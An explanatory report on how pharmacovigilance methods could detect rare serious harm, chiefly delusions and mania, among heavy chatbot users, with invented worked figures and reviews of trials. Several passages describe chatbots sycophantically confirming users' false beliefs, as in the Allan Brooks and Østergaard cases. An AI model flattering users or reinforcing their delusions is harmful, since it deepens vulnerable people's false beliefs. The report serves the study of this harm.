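# Detecting harms concentrated among a small tail of heavy AI users

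## Background: rare harm from chatbots and how drug safety finds rare harm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. Most users come to no harm, and many find chatbots helpful. A small number have come to serious harm during long and intensive use, most visibly by developing false beliefs that the chatbot's replies confirmed and elaborated. Tail harm is serious harm that falls on a small share of users and barely changes the average across all users. In the cases so far, it has fallen mostly on heavy users, meaning people who rank above a stated cut-off on a stated measure of use, such as hours or messages.

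Medicine has a long history of looking for harm that is rare, serious and easy to miss. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mainly after they go on sale. Its methods partly apply to chatbots.

### Delusions, psychosis and mania

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds against the evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions from the two standard diagnostic manuals. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Someone who thinks he has made a great discovery, but drops the idea when a mathematician points out the error, was mistaken but did not have a delusion.

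Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality. It can include delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that aren't there) and speech too disordered to follow. Mania is a disturbance of mood and energy in which a person spends days or weeks elated or irritable, sleeping little, talking fast and taking risks. Severe mania can include delusions, often grandiose ones about having a special gift or mission.

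"AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. The label fits the known cases rather loosely, because Au Yeung and colleagues find that delusions dominate the published accounts, while hallucinations are rare and disordered speech is not prominent. The usual themes are a spiritual awakening, a belief that the chatbot has become conscious, and a belief that it returns the user's romantic love.

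The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, is one of the best documented. NPR interviewed him for Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT began to credit him with a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT answered that this gave him a "unique perspective". He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient, and he contacted government authorities in two countries to warn them.

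Nobody responded, and he began to have doubts. He lost his certainty when he put the claims to Gemini, which eventually answered that they were impossible. Brooks had no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of the *New York Times* report on the case, reports that the conversations took 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day.

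Brooks may not have had a delusion in the strict sense, because he eventually gave up the belief in response to evidence. Counting such episodes requires a case definition, which is a set of written criteria for deciding whether an event is an instance of the harm.

### How a chatbot might feed a false belief

Several groups of psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed much the same mechanism. In the version that Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, ordinary use for work or study first builds trust. The user then turns to personal or philosophical subjects and mentions an odd idea that they might have kept from a friend.

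The next factor is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It arises at least partly from training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the highly rated ones, and people tend to rate agreement highly. So the model agrees with the user's odd idea. The user then states the idea more confidently, and the model generates its next reply from the whole conversation, in which both sides now accept the idea. Memory features can carry it into new conversations. Because the chatbot is available at any hour, the exchange can continue through the night, when nobody else is awake to object and lack of sleep is wearing down the user's judgement.

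Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this loop bidirectional belief amplification. The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. To test the idea, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user with some degree of paranoia, while another copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The two exchanged ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across 300 such conversations, paranoia on the user's side raised paranoia on the chatbot's side, and vice versa. This is decent evidence about how a model adapts to its partner, but weak evidence about people, since no person took part. *Technological folie à deux* presents the loop as a "theoretical risk profile".

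Real conversations are harder to get. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat records of 19 people who reported psychological harm, containing 391,562 messages. They found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, which fits the proposed loop. But without records from equally heavy users who stayed well, we can't tell whether 80% is unusual.

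The main rival explanation is that the illness drives the chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning when other people are not. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this direction equally plausible, and they accept that both may operate at once.

A single case can seldom establish whether a chatbot caused harm, even when the case is examined carefully. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and became convinced that he had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently confirmed the belief. He was admitted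 to a psychiatric ward, and seven months after discharge he was well and working full-time. Østergaard reads the case as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It may be, but first manic episodes are also common in people's twenties, and we can't observe what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

Research on the mental health harms of chatbots is still limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 papers, but only seven dealt with AI psychosis, and most of those were conceptual. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure does not separate people whom the chatbot made worse from people who were already ill. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) searched for surveillance data on these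 harms and found none.

### Why medicines stay under watch after approval

Drug regulators were in a similar position in 1961. They required tests before a medicine went on sale but had few ways to find out what happened afterwards.

Trials run before a medicine goes on sale can miss rare harms because they include too few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a medicine causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and that 3,000 volunteers take it in trials. The chance that none of them develops liver failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 volunteers for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and a single case could easily be mistaken for a coincidence. Trials are also short, and a six-month study will not detect a harm that takes two years to develop. The Stationery Office's *Report of an Independent Review of Access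 to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), an official British review, warns that some rare effects may come to light only through prolonged monitoring.

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and doctors in more than 50 countries came to prescribe it. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, it harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, of whom 40% died. Many of the 12,000 were born with severely malformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept the drug off the American market by withholding approval for lack of safety data. Individual doctors raised the public alarm. In a 1961 letter to *The Lancet*, the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally.

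One alert doctor can notice an increase of that size in so striking an injury. Aspirin's harm was harder to notice because gut bleeding has many other causes, so the extra cases looked like ordinary ones. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) reports that a doctor suspected in 1938 that aspirin could cause bleeding in the gut, but proof that it harms the gut came only in 1955. Delusions are much more like gut bleeding than like malformed limbs. People developed them long before chatbots existed, and a psychiatrist who sees one more patient with grandiose ideas has no particular reason to suspect a chatbot.

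Britain responded to thalidomide in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, named after the postage-paid cards on which doctors reported suspected harm from drugs. Each card was a spontaneous report, meaning a voluntary account of suspected harm. The scheme originally asked doctors to report at once, without proof of cause, and promised them confidentiality. Patients can now report too. The scheme handles around 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*. In 1968, ten countries with their own national systems began pooling reports through the World Health Organization, and there were 165 member countries by 2019, according to *WHODrug*.

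The work that grew out of these schemes has five stages:

1. **Collect.** Doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports to a central database.
2. **Detect a signal.** Analysts search the database for a signal, which is information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof.
3. **Assess.** Specialists examine the individual cases and look for other evidence, such as health records, to judge whether the product contributed.
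4. **Act.** The regulator or the manufacturer changes the instructions, restricts the product or withdraws it.
5. **Communicate.** They tell doctors and the public what they found, which often brings in more reports.

With spontaneous reports, nobody knows how many reactions go unreported or exactly how many people took the medicine. The number who took it is the denominator, the number of people, conversations or hours against which cases are counted. According to the Stationery Office's review, the reports cannot yield a rate without reliable figures for both, so they can only show which possible harms to investigate.

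### Where the comparison with medicines holds, and where it strains

Au Yeung and colleagues want a similar system for chatbots because no one group has all the necessary knowledge. Clinicians see patients but not how the model works. Developers have the conversation records but lack clinical training, and regulators can require changes but have no signal to act on.

Chatbot harm resembles drug harm in the respects that matter most for finding cases. The harm is rare. Hundreds of millions of people already use the products, so it is too late to rely only on tests before release. Exposure (how much, how long and in what way a person has used a system) also varies widely, as the dose of a medicine does. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 cases from the press, in which harm followed anything from less than 48 hours to several months of use, often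 at several hours a day.

The first problem with comparing chatbots to drugs is that a company can alter a chatbot at any time and keep its name, while a tablet sold under one name contains the same substance from year to year. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. Differences between models can be large. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model discouraged them. A report of harm that names only "ChatGPT" may therefore lump together products with quite different risks.

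Chatbot users also choose their own dose, as Brooks did with his 14 hours, whereas a doctor sets the dose of a prescription drug. Heavy users probably differed from other people before they started using the chatbot, for example in how lonely they were or how well they slept, and those differences might explain a higher rate of illness among them. Drug safety researchers have met this problem with painkillers and other medicines that people buy for themselves, but with chatbots it affects nearly every comparison.

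Chatbot companies can measure exposure far better than drug manufacturers can. A manufacturer does not know who took a tablet last night, but a chatbot company usually has conversation records that show who used which model, for how long and to talk about what. These records can supply the denominator that the Yellow Card scheme lacks, which is the number of people exposed, but outsiders mostly cannot see them.

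The oddest difference is that a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written, whereas a tablet has the same contents whoever swallows it. Two people using the same model on the same day can therefore have very different exposures. Dohnány and colleagues add that tests before release tend to use short simulated conversations, while real ones can go on for days. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) go further in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They argue that psychological harm cannot be monitored directly at all, because it may emerge over many conversations and depends on the individual, and they propose tracking risky behaviour in the chatbot's replies instead. That is a sensible way to use conversation records, but the claim that harm cannot be monitored directly goes too far, at least for the worst harms. A psychiatric admission is an observable event, and a hospital or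 a relative can report it even when the chatbot's replies show no sign of it.

### An example service

The calculations in the following sections use an invented chatbot with 10 million weekly users. Its heavy users are the top 1% by time spent, or 100,000 people. Over three months, 100 heavy users (1 in 1,000) and 99 of the other 9.9 million users (1 in 100,000) have a serious delusional episode involving the chatbot. The company then releases a new model that triples the heavy users' risk and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

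| Invented figures | People | Episodes in three months, old model | Episodes in three months, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Other users | 9,900,000 | 99 | 99 |
| All users | 10,000,000 | 199 | 399 |

An episode can involve the chatbot without being caused by it. Some of the 100 heavy users would have fallen ill anyway, and the hundredfold gap between the two groups under the old model may be partly due to the kind of person who becomes a heavy user. In the example, however, the new model is assumed to have caused the 200 additional episodes. These come to about 15 a week, spread across every town where the service has users, so few clinics would see more than one.

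## Why average results miss harm to a few heavy users

Studies of chatbots and well-being usually report the average change in a questionnaire score, often in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who starts at the average and drops two standard deviations ends up below about 98% of people.

In an invented example, a chatbot raises the well-being of 99% of its users by 0.05 standard deviations, too little for most of them to notice, and lowers the well-being of the other 1% by 2 standard deviations. The average change is 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 2, or about +0.03, so even a study that measured every user perfectly would report a small benefit. The average would stay above zero until about 2.4% of users suffered the large loss. With 1% harmed, the spread of scores would grow by only about 2%.

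Drug safety researchers call it effect modification when another factor, such as age or a second medicine, changes what a drug does to a person. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that analysts who don't check for it get an average across all groups, which can hide important differences in safety. With chatbots, the amount of use may be such a factor.

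### How many people a trial would need

Counting serious episodes across all users has the same problem as averaging scores. In the example service, the new model triples heavy users' risk, but the rate across all users rises only from about 2 to about 4 per 100,000 over three months.

Imagine a trial that gives the old model to one randomly chosen group, or arm, and the new model to another. Its power is the chance that it will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a difference as statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A standard approximation then gives the number of people needed in each arm:

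n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the risks under the old and new models. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two arms, and the denominator contains the difference the trial has to detect.

| Invented figures | Risk, old model | Risk, new model | People needed per arm | Episodes expected, old and new |
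|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of all users | 1.99 per 100,000 | 3.99 per 100,000 | about 1.2 million | 23 and 47 |
| Trial of heavy users only | 100 per 100,000 | 300 per 100,000 | about 7,800 | 8 and 23 |

Recruiting only heavy users makes the difference between the models 100 times larger. Because the formula squares the difference, that alone would cut the required number by a factor of 10,000. Episodes are also about 67 times more common among heavy users, which increases the chance variation and gives back a factor of 67. The net saving is about 150-fold. (The formula is rough when an arm expects only eight episodes, so a careful planner would recruit somewhat more than 7,800.)

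The larger trial would include about 12,000 heavy users in each arm, more than enough for analysts to detect the harm if they looked at those users separately. Pooling them with everyone else loses most of that information.

Either trial would also harm participants. On these figures, even the smaller one would cause about 16 extra episodes among the heavy users who received the new model. Researchers who suspected this in advance could hardly justify running either one, so much of the evidence has to come from people who are already using the product. Trials with other aims won't supply the missing evidence, and Hammad and colleagues warn against dismissing a concern just because no cases appeared in a study designed to test whether a drug works.

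### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT use and well-being and described it in two papers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) adds results by amount of use and reports a separate study of ChatGPT power users.

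The researchers recruited 2,539 American adults through an online panel and offered them $100 for completing the study. The study called for each person to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three forms of the chatbot: text, a formal and neutral voice, or a warm and engaging voice. They also randomly assigned one of three kinds of conversation. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. In total, 981 people completed the trial, an average of 109 in each of the nine conditions.

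The four main outcomes were questionnaire scores for loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with life). None of these scores measures delusions or mania.

Across all conditions, people ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. The table gives the differences between conditions, adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, and then the association with usage time itself. A dash means Fang and colleagues report no significant difference.

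| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal against open-ended conversation | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily time | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are small, and the voices' advantage over text shrank as daily use grew. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, those with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those with text. The differences between personal and open-ended conversation faded with longer use, while non-personal conversation was associated with more dependence.

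Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten equal groups by total usage time. By the end, people in the highest groups socialised significantly less and had become significantly more dependent, with more problematic use. The researchers conclude that effects on a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages or samples, and they encourage studying the most engaged users directly.

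But almost nobody in the trial used a chatbot in the way that preceded the known cases. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum. The heaviest participant averaged 27.65 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the month, which is less than Allan Brooks averaged in a single day. Fang and colleagues monitored the accounts for extreme use and saw none. Even a result for the top decile averages over about 98 people, and the top 1% would be ten people.

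### Why the link with time of use does not establish cause

The researchers randomly assigned the form of the chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot more, though the correlation was weak (−0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, which partly addresses this problem but doesn't account for events during the month. Someone who broke up with a partner in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more.

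The assigned condition also affected how much time people spent using the AI. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text, and the most common condition in the top decile was the engaging voice with no set topic. This effect makes the comparisons at equal time hard to interpret.

Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes heart attacks by raising blood pressure. Analysts who adjust for high blood pressure remove part of the harm they are trying to measure. Comparing voices at equal time may have the same problem. If an engaging voice keeps people talking for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, the comparison leaves out that harm. The engaging voice's apparent advantage of 0.11 points on dependence may therefore make it look better than it is.

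### Why the missing comparison group matters

Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot establish how using it affected them compared with not using it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention holidays and the time of year as possible reasons for the overall fall in loneliness.

Such background changes can be large. Another trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), compared university students who had an AI well-being tool with students who did not. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, probably because students were settling in, but it fell faster among those with the tool. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have credited the tool with the whole improvement.

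In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the gap remained two weeks after people could use AI again. They found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

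This is better evidence of cause than the link with usage time in the MIT and OpenAI trial. It suggests that ordinary use makes people slightly lonelier, at least compared with suddenly giving it up. But the fall of 0.10 standard deviations is again an average. Everyone could have become a little less lonely, or 5% of people could have improved by two standard deviations while the rest did not change.

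Zhao and colleagues also found no sign that people who used AI for more time each day benefited more from stopping, though people who had held their accounts for longer did. The daily-use result is some evidence against a simple relationship in which each extra hour adds harm. It is weak evidence about the heaviest users, because participants reported their own daily time and had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who could not bear to stop.

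### Who left, and what an absence of cases would mean

The MIT and OpenAI researchers recruited 2,539 people, but 1,558 of them (61%) do not appear in the results. Most probably lost interest or found the daily surveys tedious. But the completion rules could also have removed the heavy users who were harmed most. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task for several days in a row or did not return the weekly surveys on time, and a participant who spent a week in a psychiatric ward would have done both.

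If five of the original 2,539 had developed delusions and all five had stopped filling in surveys, the results for the 981 would be the same. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published results can't rule it out.

Hammad and colleagues call the general problem informative censoring, which means people leave a study for reasons connected with the outcome. Statistical corrections help only in some cases. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the two-week period. The analysis assumed that people who left would have resembled people who stayed and whose earlier answers were similar. This assumption is reasonable for someone who left out of boredom, but not for someone who left because of a sudden change that no earlier answer predicted.

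Suppose, though, that a study has followed all n of its participants and found no cases. By the rule of three, the largest risk still compatible with that result is about 3 in n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. As in the earlier liver failure example, if each person's risk is p, the chance that none of the n people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and says readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for cases and for how long.

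Even if the researchers had examined all 981 participants and found no delusional episodes, a risk of 3/981, or about 1 in 330, over 28 days would remain possible. On a service with 10 million users, that would be about 30,000 people a month, roughly 500 times the rate in the example service under its old model. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 people with no cases, and they would all have to be heavy users if the question is about heavy users. Even if all 981 participants had been heavy users of the example service, there would have been a 74% chance of seeing no episodes in 28 days.

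The rule also stops being useful when a harm has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups who did not receive it. Delusions also occur without chatbots, so any study of heavy users large enough to be informative will probably find some.

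### Evidence that the same product can help some people and harm others

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that a chatbot helps most users and harms a few. Research on social media offers some evidence that effects can differ between users in direction as well as size. One proposed explanation is the differential susceptibility to media effects model, in which the same content affects people differently depending on their character, stage of development and social circumstances.

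Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked 63 Dutch adolescents six times a day for a week how happy they felt and whether they had used social media. On average, their happiness was no different after they had used it. But after passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt much the same and 10% felt worse. The 10% is only about six people, and with about 34 answers from each adolescent, it is uncertain which group any one of them belongs in. Still, a statistical model that let the effect of passive use vary between adolescents fitted the data significantly better than one that assumed the same effect for everyone.

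A larger study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), found a bleaker pattern in 44,211 daily diaries collected from 479 Dutch adolescents over 100 days. For 60% of them, social media use was associated with worse results across well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, with no benefit on any of the three. For another 13.6%, it was associated with harm on one measure and benefit on another, so even one person's average across the measures can hide harm.

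The share of adolescents who seem to be harmed varies a lot between studies, and it isn't clear that they are always the same people. *Changing or stable?* measured social media's effect on each adolescent's well-being in two rounds. The average effect was close to zero both times, but the correlation between individual effects in the two rounds was only 0.11. Either susceptibility changes with circumstances, or much of the apparent variation is measurement error. Both possibilities are reasons not to identify vulnerable users once and then monitor only them.

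*Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* argues instead that social media use is linked to well-being because different kinds of people use it differently, not because the use itself causes harm. Its main evidence is a set of studies that followed the same people over time and found no association. This is a fair objection to studies that only compare heavy users with light ones. It is less convincing against Beyens and colleagues, who also followed the same people and found no average association, but found that the association varied between individuals. Neither side has established causation for individual adolescents, who might scroll because they already feel bad.

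Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that an assistant might help one user reflect on a worry while encouraging another to keep seeking reassurance. Treating this as a hypothesis seems right, because the social media studies measured ordinary ups and downs in mood, which are very different from psychosis. Those studies support looking for different effects in different people, but they don't show how many chatbot users come to serious harm.

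### Alternatives to the average

The most direct remedy is subgroup analysis, which estimates the effect separately for a group such as heavy users. In the example, it reduces the required trial size from 1.2 million people per arm to 7,800. The reduction depends heavily on choosing the right group. If the analysts chose the top 10% of users instead of the top 1%, nine in ten people in the group would have the same low risk as everyone else, and the trial would need about 82,000 people per arm.

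Testing subgroups can also produce false findings. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of a harmless product has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. If analysts test 20 independent subgroups, by age, sex, country and so on, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They can correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 20, but this raises the number of heavy users needed from 7,800 to about 14,900 per arm. They need fewer heavy users if they name them as the main subgroup before seeing the data. Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off between overlooking a harmed subgroup by relying on an average and finding a false one through a badly designed subgroup analysis.

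Hammad and colleagues point out that randomisation makes the arms of a trial comparable as a whole, but not necessarily the subgroups within them. If the new model keeps people talking for longer, some moderate users will become heavy users in that arm only, and the heavy users in the two arms will no longer be comparable. Analysts can avoid this by classifying everyone by how much they used AI before the trial.

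Analysts can also estimate quantile effects, which compare the same position in two groups, such as the score that separates the lowest 1% from the rest, instead of comparing averages. They don't need to know in advance who is at risk. In the invented case where 1% of users, otherwise typical, lose 2 standard deviations, the median score rises by 0.04 while the lowest-1% mark falls by 0.10. The lowest-5% mark falls by only 0.01, so analysts who checked only that mark would probably miss the harm.

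Estimating the 1st percentile takes about 14 times as many people as estimating an average to the same precision. Comparing the 1st percentiles of two groups also does not show how individuals changed. The people at the bottom of one group may differ from those at the bottom of the other, and a cheerful user whose mood falls from far above average to slightly below it would not affect the 1st percentile.

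For serious harm, counting severe events is usually better than averaging scores. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises that in medicine, quality-of-life scales can indicate overall well-being but cannot replace a detailed check for specific harms. A trial comparing average scores would need nearly 40,000 people per arm to distinguish the chatbot that harms 1% of its users from one that gives everybody the same small benefit and harms nobody. A trial counting severe declines would need about 1,600 per arm, assuming that 0.5% of people have a severe decline whichever chatbot they use and that the harmful chatbot causes one in another 1%.

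The drawback of counting events is that somebody has to find them and decide which ones qualify. A count also misses milder harm, such as a user who becomes steadily more isolated without ever reaching a crisis. And counting mistakes make a difference between the arms harder to detect, even when they are equally common in both. Suppose the researchers in the heavy-user trial wrongly count an extra 1 in 1,000 people in each arm as having had a delusional episode. The risks then appear to be 2 and 4 per 1,000 instead of 1 and 3, so a tripling looks like a doubling, and the trial needs about 11,700 people per arm instead of 7,800.

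## Defining heavy use and defining a case

A company that wants to count serious episodes among heavy users has to define who is a heavy user and what counts as a serious episode. A careless definition of either can hide a model's dangers or make a harmless model look dangerous.

### Measuring exposure

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Time in conversation | Total dose, on one scale for text and voice | The subject of the conversation; idle time can inflate it |
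| Messages | Activity, cheaply counted | The length of each message; agents can inflate it enormously |
| Longest conversation | One runaway exchange in an otherwise ordinary history | A belief that the user carries through many short conversations |
| Active days | Habit | A burst of a few very long days |
| Use at night | Probable loss of sleep | Daytime spirals; it also picks up shift workers |
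| Share of emotional talk | Attachment and distress | Delusions about mathematics, physics or money |

Phang and colleagues measured use by time in their trial because people exchange messages at different rates in speech and in writing. Someone may type five questions in one message but ask them one by one when speaking. But records show only when each message arrived, not whether the person was at the screen in between. Analysts therefore have to choose how long a silence ends a session, and if they set the limit too long, they will count breaks such as lunch as use.

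Message counts have become less useful for identifying heavy users now that chatbots also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. A programmer may type one request and leave while the agent exchanges several hundred messages with the model. Suppose the example service ranks its users by messages, and such accounts take 60,000 of the top 100,000 places even though their owners have the ordinary low risk. They push 60,000 of the true heavy users into the "other" group. The top 100,000 now have about 41 episodes instead of 100, and the gap in risk between the two groups shrinks from 100-fold to about 25-fold, although nobody's risk has changed.

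The company can avoid this by counting only what a person typed or spoke. Ordinary work use is harder to deal with, since a translator may talk to a chatbot all day and come to no harm. Excluding work topics could miss people like Østergaard's patient, who began with his master's thesis. Counting only emotional talk could miss people like Allan Brooks, who talked about mathematics. Nine of the 19 people whose records Moore and colleagues studied had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

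The period over which use is measured matters as much as the choice of measure. A person's busiest week and longest conversation are better guides than a long-run average, which can make heavy use look light. One of those 19 people exchanged 5,677 messages over 882 days, about six a day counting both sides, but 1,054 of them were in a single conversation. Another person's median conversation had six messages and the longest had 1,542. Spread over a year, Brooks's 300 hours would average 49 minutes a day.

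Some relevant facts are not in the records. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, recommend that clinicians ask patients how attached they feel to the chatbot, whether overnight use has disrupted their sleep, and whether they have told it beliefs they have kept from other people. The psychiatrist John Torous, interviewed for Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), lists conversations of thousands of messages as a risk, along with believing the chatbot is sentient and perhaps using voice. Belief in sentience is awkward to include in a measure of exposure because it may already be part of the delusion.

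The timing of the ranking also matters, because illness can drive chatbot use. If the company ranks people by their use during the same three months in which it counts episodes, some will enter the heavy group because they have already fallen ill. Ranking people by their use in the previous three months avoids this problem, but would probably have classed Brooks as a light user. The company needs both rankings, because earlier use is better for estimating who is at risk and current use is better for finding people who are in trouble now.

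### OpenAI's study of voice-mode power users

Phang and colleagues had access to more real usage data than outsiders do. Starting in late 2024, they identified each day the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's live spoken conversation feature. Anyone who made the list once stayed in the study, so the group of power users grew well beyond 1,000. A random sample of voice-mode users served as controls.

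The researchers then ran 25 automatic classifiers on the transcripts. Each classifier is a language model given a written question to answer about the conversation, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name. No person read the conversations. For the main analysis, the researchers kept the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English and calculated how often each person's conversations triggered each classifier.

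Even among power users, a few people account for much of the emotional talk. Most of these users triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top decile, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a small number of people they fired in more than half of all conversations.

Phang and colleagues ranked people by how often they triggered each classifier, not by how much they used ChatGPT, so the "last decile" is not necessarily the heaviest tenth of users. A curve drawn from this ranking has to rise. Their comparison of power users with controls is better evidence that emotional talk goes with heavy use. Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and they triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

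People needed only one very busy day to qualify as power users. About half of them used the product on fewer than 14 days, so the group mixed people with a steady habit and people who had a short burst of heavy use. This is arguably a strength for finding delusional spirals, since Brooks had such a burst. But the rule missed people who only typed, and the share of conversations is a poor measure of dose because an all-night conversation counts the same as a question about the weather. Emotional talk is also not the same as harm, and nobody checked whether any of the 6,000 people in the study became ill.

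### Does harm concentrate among heavy users?

The premise that harm concentrates among heavy users is plausible but needs testing. Most known cases involve very heavy use, but people found them through the press and support groups, and extreme use helps make a story newsworthy. Only 22.7% of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* mention intensive use, although the form for relatives did not ask about it. Augustin and colleagues note that nobody knows how many intensive users come to no harm.

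A concentration curve is a simple test of whether harm is concentrated among heavy users. The analyst ranks all users from heaviest to lightest and plots the cumulative share of cases against the cumulative share of users. If use had no connection with harm, the heaviest 10% of users would have about 10% of the cases, and the curve would be a straight diagonal. The further the curve bows above the diagonal, the more concentrated the harm is among heavy users.

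| Invented figures: heaviest users included | Share of episodes, old model | Share of episodes, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50% | 75% |
| Top 10% | 55% | 77% |
| Top 50% | 75% | 87% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% |

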